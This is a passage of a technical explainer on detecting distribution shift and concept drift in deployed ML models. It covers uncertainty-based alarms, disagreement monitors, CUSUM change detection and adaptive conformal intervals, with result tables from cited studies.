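A batch can be unusual even when every input in it is ordinary. If half of a lender's applicants are normally under 40, one applicant aged 35 is not unusual, but 70 applicants under 40 in a batch of 100 is four standard errors above the expected 50. Two-sample tests can detect such differences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old scores but only 40% of the new ones are below 0.35, the gap at that point is 20 percentage points.

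### Setting the false alarm rate

To build an alarm, the operator takes data from the old process that the model didn't train on, draws many batches of the size planned for deployment, and records a statistic for each, such as the average entropy. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the threshold, which gives a false alarm rate of about 5% per batch as long as the process doesn't change.

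Many monitors in use have a fixed threshold, which can cause false alarms when batches are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no change. One detector was the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring. With its usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 people, on about 12 days with 150 people, and on none with 300 or more. Small samples produce uneven histograms by chance, and the threshold isn't adjusted for sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size.

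Input monitors also have to test many features. With 14 independent features, each tested daily at the 5% level, at least one false alarm would occur on about half of days. Stricter tests reduce false alarms but miss more small shifts. An uncertainty score combines the features into one number, so it needs only one test, and features the model ignores can't affect it.

### Uncertainty Drift Detection

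Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a method called Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD). It works as follows:

1. A network trains on the first 5% of a data stream.
2. For each new input, the network makes 50 or 100 predictions with Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average prediction or, for numerical outcomes, the variance of the predictions.
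3. A change detector called ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent scores. It looks for a way to split the window into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than a threshold. If it finds one, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.
4. After an alarm, the operator obtains labels for the most recent inputs, equal to 1% of the stream. The network then retrains on these and its original training data.

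Baier and colleagues tuned ADWIN's sensitivity on the next 10% of each stream so that ADWIN would detect one change there. If it detected none, they used a default value. This procedure doesn't let the user choose a false alarm rate or guarantee one.

The first tests of UDD used two synthetic datasets with known changes, some harmful and some harmless. UDD detected every harmful change and raised no false alarms. Its average delay was 133 observations on one dataset and 247 on the other. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector on the individual features had shorter average delays of 66 and 50 observations, but it raised 17 and 11 false alarms.

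The other ten datasets were real, and nobody knows exactly when their processes changed. Baier and colleagues therefore judged each detector by the accuracy of the retrained model. This measure is indirect, because retraining at arbitrary times can also improve accuracy. They controlled for this by giving the other schedules the same number of retrainings as UDD. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient for five of the eight classification datasets and the average for all eight. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

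| Data | No retraining | Evenly spaced | Feature test | UDD | Error monitor with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying insects, abrupt changes | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Network attacks | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gas sensors | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Electricity prices | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Webcam images | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
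| Average of eight | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

UDD had the best result among the schedules with limited labels on seven of these datasets and tied with the feature test on the webcam images. It also did best on both datasets with numerical outcomes (bicycle rentals and air quality), though on air quality it was only slightly better than never retraining.

On average, retraining at evenly spaced times achieved 78% of UDD's improvement over a model that never retrained, so most of the benefit came from retraining itself and the rest from the timing of the alarms.

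A follow-up study found a less consistent benefit from timing retraining by uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) tested the same kind of alarm with five ways of computing uncertainty on seven of the classification datasets. It compared evenly and randomly spaced retraining with retraining timed by one of the five methods, SWAG, which samples networks from a distribution fitted to the weights during training. Retraining on SWAG's alarms gave clearly better predictions on three datasets, there was little difference on two, and evenly spaced retraining did better on the other two. On one of these last two, SWAG was also the weakest of the five methods, so another method might have done better there.

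Winter and colleagues also found that the choice of uncertainty method hardly mattered for timing the retraining. SWAG was much better calibrated than the others on most datasets, but the entropy of a single ordinary network worked about as well. ADWIN's sensitivity setting did matter, and they used values from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰ for different datasets. An operator without examples of past changes would struggle to choose a value.

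### Which changes set off UDD's alarms?

Only the inputs can trigger UDD's first alarm on any stream, because the network has received no new labels by then. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that UDD can't detect a change in P(y|x) alone, and they assume such changes are rare in practice.

The study's experiments could barely test this assumption. Even the harmful synthetic changes were made by altering feature distributions. In the real data, the known causes of change also affect the inputs. Temperature changes how insects fly past a sensor, ageing alters gas sensor readings, and weather changes how a webcam image looks. The correct labels for given inputs may have changed too, but the alarms would have responded to the changes in the inputs. Electricity prices are the most likely exception, since the market's response to the same demand can change, but the study doesn't separate this kind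 of shift from changes in the inputs.

Later alarms are harder to interpret because, after retraining, ADWIN's window may contain scores from both the old and the new network. A difference between the two sets of scores doesn't necessarily mean that the data changed again.

Baier and colleagues also show that, within each dataset, predictions with higher uncertainty tended to have larger errors. This supports using uncertainty as a proxy for error, but a score can rank individual predictions well and still fail to rise when the overall error rate does.

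Other work also supports using uncertainty to detect drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* reports that counting the inputs in a classifier's uncertain region produced far fewer false alarms than monitoring features. *On the Connection between Concept Drift and Uncertainty in Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that confidence could also indicate drift in models that predict numerical outcomes.

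### Monitoring disagreement between models

A monitor can track how much other models disagree with the deployed model, instead of tracking that model's own uncertainty. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed one and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. Because the student was trained on old inputs, it tends to make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. The method doesn't need labels to detect these mistakes because it compares the student's predictions with the deployed model's.

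A more recent method, D3M, looks for models that fit the old data but disagree on the new inputs (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*). It is designed to need no training data after deployment. The classifier's last layer gives a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single value, and the deployed prediction is the class with the highest average probability.

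To calibrate the alarm, D3M takes a batch of inputs from the old process and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from these distributions. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the deployed predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches. In deployment, it does the same with a new batch and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the rates from the old batches.

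D3M draws the alternative labels at random from the predicted probabilities, so it is also a kind of uncertainty monitor. Suppose the model is 90% confident about each of 50 inputs. If we ignore the extra spread in the logits, a set of alternative labels differs from the model's predictions on 5 inputs on average, and the set that differs most out of 5,000 typically differs on about 14. If confidence drops to 80%, these numbers rise to 10 and about 21.

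### What D3M's theory guarantees

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M with two classes. Instead of drawing at random, it considers every model of a given type that fits the old data well enough, and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. Write ε_p for the highest disagreement rate that such a model can reach on old inputs, and ε_q for the highest on new inputs. There are three cases:

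- If none of these models disagrees more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.
- If ε_q is larger than ε_p, the monitor detects the shift with high probability, given enough training data and a large enough batch. Larger increases in disagreement need smaller batches.
- If some models disagree more on the new inputs but ε_q is no larger than ε_p, the detection rate stays near the false alarm rate, however large the batch. A more accurate deployed model makes this case less likely.

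The theory excludes concept shift. It also defines a harmful shift as one that increases disagreement, which isn't the same as one that increases errors.

If the true labelling rule is among the models considered, a harmful input shift implies more disagreement, because the true rule fits the old data and disagrees with the deployed model exactly where that model is wrong. But disagreement can also rise without a harmful shift. For example, two models that predict loan default might agree on all salaried borrowers, who make up the old data, and disagree on the self-employed. If many self-employed people then apply, disagreement rises even if the deployed model is right about all of them.

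Nguyen and colleagues show that more disagreement would prove harm if the disagreement rate rose by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is an upper bound on the models' errors on old data, and κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. No real shift can therefore meet the condition, and the evidence that D3M detects harm comes from its experiments.

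### How well D3M detected harmful shifts

Three of the datasets contained shifts known to reduce accuracy. One model was trained to predict heart disease using data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then received data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. Another classified CIFAR-10 photographs, then received a newer set made to resemble them. A third screened tissue images for cancer, then received images from another hospital.

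The comparison included several two-sample tests. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton had studied such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019), applying them to inputs and to the features and outputs of trained networks. Black box shift detection compares the model's outputs on old and new data. A domain classifier is a second model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and better-than-chance accuracy indicates a shift. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, trains new models to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on the new batch. The ensemble test compared the distribution of the ensemble's entropy before and after the shift, so it directly tested an uncertainty alarm.

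The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 inputs, at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%.

| Monitor | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photos, 10 | Photos, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Ensemble entropy | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
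| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Ensemble entropy was barely better than chance with 10 patients or tissue images, but quite useful with 50. A model-based score can be better than an input test when new inputs look like the old ones. The new photographs looked so similar to the old ones that the domain classifier detected almost nothing, but ensemble entropy detected the shift 68% of the time.

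D3M's rates are probably somewhat better than an operator would get. The researchers chose its settings partly by how well they detected the known harmful shifts, which an operator couldn't do for a future shift. They also averaged only over training runs whose false alarm rate on old data was below 10%, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could filter runs the same way before deployment. Even with this filter, the heart disease result for 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. With 200 inputs per batch, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets.

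The fourth dataset had records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it on earlier patients and tested it on half-year periods from 2018 to 2021, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell, and every monitor detected the shift. The first test is more informative, because a simple check of patients' ages would have detected the shift in the second.

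### Harmless shifts

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it raises a model's expected loss too far above the original level. By this standard, many input shifts are harmless. For example, a lender that opens a branch in a new town may get different applicants whose risks the model predicts just as well. Disagreement methods are meant to ignore such shifts. They check whether equally good models would make different predictions, so a change in a feature that doesn't affect any of the models' predictions causes no disagreement.

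In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in practice. Their method, CALD, is a successor to D3M for pretrained models that receive a whole training table as input and predict new rows without retraining. CALD briefly trains the model's last part to predict a small set of labelled old cases correctly while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the old cases, these goals conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the batch is different, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually low error on the old cases sets off the alarm.

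They tested CALD on two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, with batches of 128 inputs and a target false alarm rate of 5%. Seven of the 14 shifts tested reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points and counted as harmful. The table averages the published alarm rates separately for the harmful shifts and the other seven.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 96% | 58% |
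| Maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test | 94% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, a measure of unfamiliarity | 65% | 39% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

Plain entropy detected harmful shifts about as well as the best version of CALD, but it raised more false alarms on harmless ones. On census records used to predict income, accuracy rose by 9 points after the shift, but the entropy monitor raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none. However, CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

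CALD's guarantee limits false alarms only on batches with no shift at all. With 50 reference batches and a target of 5%, the false alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This bound doesn't strictly apply to the results in the table, because the researchers used known shifts to choose a learning rate for each dataset. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

The remaining alarms on harmless shifts have a more basic cause. If labels stay the same for given inputs, accuracy falls only when inputs that the model gets wrong become more common. A monitor can't identify those inputs without new labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a monitor like CALD therefore can't perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

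### Estimating the damage while labels are late

Old labels can help estimate how harmful a shift is. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of group A and 15% of group B, and each group makes up half of the old data, for an average error of 10%. If group B grows to 80%, the expected error is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. If group A grows to 80% instead, the expected error is 7%, although an input test would measure the two shifts as equally large. This calculation, called importance weighting, needs no new labels but assumes the error rate within each group hasn't changed.

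Another approach trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. Solozobov describes such a method by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which raises an alarm when the predicted errors increase. This method also misses a pure concept shift.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that faulty data can make these estimates inaccurate. Its example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. A drop in recorded listening may mean that users are listening less, or that a failed database join replaced their activity with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches new cases to old ones and assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did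 not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. After the join failed, many users with zero recorded activity were still active, so they were less likely to cancel than earlier users whose recorded zero was accurate. The failed join changed the relationship between recorded inputs and outcomes without any change in users' behaviour.

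Leest and colleagues propose recording how the system produced each input, for example whether a join succeeded. Engineers can then reproduce a fault on old labelled data, weight those data to match the current users, and measure the model's performance directly. In experiments with simulated faults, combining fault reproduction with weighting generally improved the performance estimates. The method requires someone to notice the fault first, and it still assumes that users with the same true characteristics behave as before.

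### What an alarm and its silence are worth

A label-free alarm at a 5% level is evidence that the inputs have changed. How likely it is to mean a drop in accuracy depends on how common harmless shifts are. Suppose that 88 of 100 weekly batches come from an unchanged process, 7 follow a harmless input shift, 3 follow a harmful one, and 2 follow a pure concept shift. With the average rates of the entropy monitor above, the expected results are:

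| State of the process | Batches | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88 | 4.4 | 83.6 |
| Harmless input shift | 7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Harmful input shift | 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Pure concept shift | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Only about a quarter of the alarms accompany a harmful change of either kind, so an alarm is a good reason to obtain labels for some recent cases but not to withdraw the model immediately.

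When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability of a large harmful input shift falls from 3% to about 0.1%, but the probability of a pure concept shift stays at about 2%. The drop depends on the batch size, since the same monitor could easily miss the input shift in a batch of 10 inputs.

The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the model was reliable to begin with. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, point out that a test can correctly find no shift while many cases belong to types with few training examples. A classic way to estimate the probability that the next case is of a new type is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. If 80 types of borrower appear once each among 1,000 loans, about 8% of future applicants should be of types the data don't contain. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, Pal and colleagues estimated that about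 95% of cases had a main diagnosis with fewer than five examples. Such figures depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the cases, and broader diagnostic groups would give a lower percentage.

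## How quickly do observed outcomes reveal a break?

Observed outcomes can reveal a large break within a few observations, but a small one may take dozens. Detection takes longer if the operator accepts fewer false alarms or if the outcomes arrive late. Unlike the inputs, outcomes can also reveal a pure concept shift.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard method for detecting a change in a stream of observations is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It gives each observation x a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

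ℓ(x) = ln(probability density of x after the change / probability density of x before it)

The score is positive if x is more likely under the new process and negative if it is more likely under the old one. CUSUM adds up the scores but never lets the total W fall below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + ℓ(x))

In the earlier growth example, a fall in the long-run mean made the model overpredict by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If x is the forecast minus the outcome, its mean rises from 0 to 2 at the break, and the score works out as ℓ(x) = 2x − 2. Here is how the total might develop, with an alarm threshold of 6.9:

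| Period | Forecast minus outcome | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Before the break | −0.6 | −3.2 | 0 |
| After the break | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| After the break | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| After the break | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 (alarm) |

The error of 1.5 lies inside the model's 90% interval, which allows errors up to 1.645, but it still adds evidence of a break. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would produce a large negative total, which later evidence would first have to cancel.

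*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with a tiny shift of 0.1 standard deviations after observation 500. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it occurs when the threshold is 2, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112.

Fortunately, the trade-off is favourable. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general result that the mean time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. This leads to a simple approximation:

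delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, is the average score after the change. For normally distributed errors whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, this divergence is δ²/2. The table gives the average detection delay at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

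| Shift in standard deviations | Information per observation | Delay, simple formula | Delay, corrected | Delay, judging each observation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 | 210 |

The corrected figures use a more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. The simple formula sets the threshold at ln(1,000), or 6.9, which is higher than necessary for small shifts. At a shift of 0.5, that threshold would produce a false alarm only about once in 14,000 observations. The last column is for a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single observation is extreme enough. It ignores earlier observations, which delays detection most when the shift is small.

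*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that when false alarms are rare, no method using the same observations can have a much shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Real monitors usually do worse than the table shows, because this version of CUSUM is given the size and direction of the shift in advance.

### In quarters and days

With quarterly data, a delay of 3.5 observations is about ten months. A delay of 55 is almost 14 years, and even the corrected figure of 31 is nearly eight years. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 quarters is a very strict standard, since it means one every 250 years.

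If an economist accepted one false alarm every 25 years, the monitor would take about two quarters to detect a shift of 2 standard deviations and about 15 quarters to detect a shift of 0.5, according to the corrected approximation. The US recession of 2007–2009 lasted about six quarters, so the monitor would probably have detected the larger shift during the recession, but not the smaller one.

With daily market data, 1,000 observations span about four years. The larger shift takes less than a week to detect, and the smaller one takes 11 weeks by the simple formula or six by the corrected one.

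### Intervals made from past errors

Observed errors can also set the width of a model's intervals, and conformal prediction does this for any model. In the simplest version, called split conformal prediction, the operator records the size of the model's error on each case in a dataset kept out of training. With 99 such errors, a 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

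The method assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This holds even if the model is poor, but not after a break, when new errors differ from the old ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a way to adjust the width after each outcome. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps a running level, which is the miss rate it uses to look up the interval. At a level of 0.1 the interval uses the 90th percentile of past errors, and at 0.01 it uses the 99th. The update is

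new level = old level + step × (target miss rate − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. A miss rate below zero is impossible, so ACI then issues an unbounded interval, which contains every possible outcome. The next seven outcomes all count as hits and bring the level back to zero.

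A smaller step makes ACI steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, and with that step ACI reaches an unbounded interval after 23 misses in a row.

### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

ACI's guarantee concerns the miss rate over many forecasts. If the level starts at the target of 0.1, then after T forecasts

|miss rate − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + step) / (step × T)

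With a step of 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T, so the miss rate must be within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 forecasts and within 1.9 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with many breaks. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because it covers only the average over the stream.

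The guarantee does not apply to the next forecast alone. A forecaster could meet it by repeatedly issuing nine unbounded intervals followed by an empty one. ACI can behave a little like this after a large break. In the growth example, the interval would have to widen from ±1.645 to about ±3.28 to contain 90% of outcomes again. If all the past errors come from before the break, this width corresponds to a level of about 0.001. A step of 0.05 is too coarse to hold the level there, so ACI alternates between unbounded intervals and intervals that are too narrow. Most implementations reduce this problem by updating the stock of past errors.

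Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) works well on average. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, and they present results for four where fixed-level intervals clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which ACI's coverage stayed close to 90% during the 2008 crisis. However, they measured coverage over two-year windows, so a month in which every interval missed would lower it by only about four percentage points.

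*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) tested 90% intervals on 48 economic and financial series. Coverage averaged 78.1% for split conformal prediction and 88.4% for ACI. On the worst series, split conformal prediction covered 52.4% of outcomes and ACI covered 79.5%.

A variant of ACI that combines several step sizes still reacted late to the 2021–23 inflation surge in Germany and Romania, and it lost coverage during the transition. Oancea's method widened its intervals sooner because it also gives more weight to past errors from periods with similar inputs. But its intervals were among the widest in the comparison, and removing its parts one at a time showed that this weighting accounted for only a small part of its reliability.

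### Nine breaks with known dates

Operators sometimes know the date of a possible break in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market began to settle trades every five minutes instead of every thirty. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, calculated a 90% interval for daily prices in New South Wales from errors before that date and kept its width fixed. The interval contained only 206 of the next 400 daily prices, or 51.5%. The settlement change may not be the only cause, because those 400 days run to November 2022 and include the surge in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

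Li compared two ways of using the announced date. The restarted quantile discards all errors from before that date and calculates the interval from the rest. Its first two intervals are unbounded because it needs two new errors to calculate a finite one. Restarted ACI adjusts the interval's width after each hit or miss. On the announced date, it resets the width using all the errors so far, then adjusts it in larger steps for a while.

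The restarted quantile suits a trader who has to bid tomorrow and needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the price. If errors after the break are independent, its coverage approaches 90% at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of new errors, and Li proves that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Restarted ACI suits an auditor who reviews a finished quarter and needs about 10% of its intervals to have missed. Under certain conditions, its miss rate over a finished period approaches 10% at the faster rate of 1/n, but this doesn't guarantee that the next interval has a 90% chance of containing the price.

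Simulations gave similar results. Fifty forecasts after a shift of 5 standard deviations, the restarted quantile's coverage was 3.5 points from 90% on average, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that didn't know the date of the shift and 8.1 for ordinary ACI. Over the first 50 forecasts after a shift of 2 standard deviations, restarted ACI's miss rate was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for ordinary ACI and 4.9 for the restarted quantile.

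The real breaks gave less clear results. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points the next interval's coverage was from 90%, averaged over the period. Li measured this coverage on all the errors from each day to the end of the period.

| Announced change | Coverage of the fixed interval | Restarted quantile | Restarted ACI | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, reserve pricing, March 2019 | 90.0% | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
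| Texas, reserve pricing, March 2020 | 89.3% | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Australia, five-minute settlement, October 2021 | 51.5% | 49.1 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| Texas, cap on offers, January 2022 | 88.5% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| US Federal Reserve decision, March 2022 | 66.0% | 3.6 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Eastern US, reserve pricing, October 2022 | 98.0% | 11.0 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Australia, administered price cap, December 2022 | 99.0% | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
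| Australia, market price cap, July 2025 | 89.5% | 35.2 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| Texas, new real-time market, December 2025 | 76.9% | 6.9 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

The announcement of a change was weak evidence of a harmful break. After four of the nine changes, the fixed interval's coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, and after two others the interval became too wide. Ordinary ACI came closer to 90% coverage than the restarted quantile in six cases, and closer than restarted ACI in six. Many of these differences are small, and Li judged that only the Australian settlement change was large enough to detect a benefit from restarting ACI in its data.

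A method's average miss rate can be close to the target even when the coverage of individual intervals is far from it. In the same case, another ACI variant, which combines several step sizes, had a miss rate within 1.2 points of the target over the 400 days. But by the measure in the table, the coverage of its next interval was 36 points from 90% on average. Some of that gap probably reflects further price changes during the period, which no method could have predicted.

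### Does a wider interval add anything to the errors?

*On the Connection between Concept Drift and Uncertainty in Industrial Artificial Intelligence* reports a simulation in which intervals widened right after a pure concept shift. The outcome was a linear function of one input plus random noise. Halfway through the 1,000 observations, the slope and intercept changed, but the distribution of the input didn't. Two models estimated a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, and both kept learning from each new observation.

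The models learned from the outcomes throughout, as the random forest did in the loan-application experiments, so the outcomes supplied the signal that widened the interval. The paper nevertheless calls the wider interval an "unsupervised indicator" of drift, meaning one that needs no outcomes.

The way quantile models learn may explain the widening. Suppose a model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles, and new outcomes suddenly lie above both estimates. Each standard update raises the upper estimate by 0.95 of a step and the lower one by only 0.05, so the gap grows until the upper estimate reaches the new outcomes.

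Around the change, the interval's width had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error, so it gave almost no extra information to an operator who was already watching the errors.

Lorden's result makes this a general limit. If a width depends only on past outcomes and forecasts, an alarm based on it can't do much better than CUSUM on the same data. ACI is likely to do worse, because its level responds only to hits and misses. After a shift of 2 standard deviations, the miss rate of a fixed 90% interval rises from 10% to 64%, and each hit or miss carries 0.86 units of information, compared with 2 for the error itself. After a shift of 0.5, the miss rate rises only to 14%, and each hit or miss carries 0.009 units, about a fourteenth of the 0.125 carried by the error.

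A simple alarm raised after three misses in a row detects both shifts more slowly than CUSUM. Its false alarms occur about once in 1,100 forecasts, close to the rate in the CUSUM table. Its average delay is about 8 forecasts for the larger shift and 400 for the smaller one, compared with 3 and 31 for CUSUM.

A wider interval can still add information if it also responds to the inputs, as in Oancea's method. Unlike an alarm alone, it gives people a more realistic range to plan with until someone repairs the model.

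### Detecting a change without knowing the distributions

CUSUM needs the probability distributions of the errors before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that operators usually don't know these distributions. Conformal test martingales don't need them because they use only the rank of each new error among all the errors so far.

The method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

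1. Calculate p, the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the newest one, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by a betting function of p whose average is 1, such as 0.5/√p. An error in the top 1% multiplies the capital by 5, and one in the middle multiplies it by 0.71.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 20. Without a change, the bets are fair, so the probability that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

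*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using these martingales to trigger retraining. In a test on wine-quality data, the capital began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the type of model whose accuracy fell most.

The method is weak when the change comes late. With the betting function above, the capital typically shrinks during a quiet period, to about four billionths after 100 observations. Evidence of a change must first make up this loss. CUSUM avoids this problem with its floor at zero. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

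They start a new bet at every observation and combine the results. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, this shortened the typical delay by a factor of up to about 350. A version that limits the frequency of false alarms has the same approximate delay as CUSUM, ln(mean time between false alarms) divided by the information per observation, without knowing the distribution before or after the change. This holds only in the limit where false alarms are rare and the change follows a long stable period. After an early change, the new errors soon outnumber the old ones, so the method ranks new errors mostly against each other.

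### When only some cases have labels

Labels can be expensive even when they are available immediately, for example if a doctor has to check each image. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number needed by letting a second model label the remaining cases. The method then uses the true labels to correct for that model's mistakes:

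estimated error rate = apparent error rate on unlabelled cases + (true − apparent error rate on labelled cases)

Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 11%, but the true rate there is 15%. The corrected estimate is then 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, though a better model makes it more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

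In the experiments, each time step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The table shows when the true average error rate passed the limit and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Limit passed | Combined method | Labelled cases only | Unlabelled cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 | No alarm |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 | Not reported |

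The unlabelled cases therefore shortened the delay by about 20% in one task and 12% in the other. A stronger labelling model helped more. In the language-model task, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. These results also depend on a fairly lenient limit on false alarms, since the default settings allowed a 25% probability of ever raising one.

A long period of low error also slows this monitor, because the monitor averages errors over the whole time since deployment. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 20% to 40% and the tolerance is 5 points. If the jump comes after 200 steps, the true average takes another 67 steps to pass the limit. If the jump comes after 2,000 steps, the true average takes another 667. Both figures exclude any delay from statistical uncertainty.

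### When outcomes arrive late

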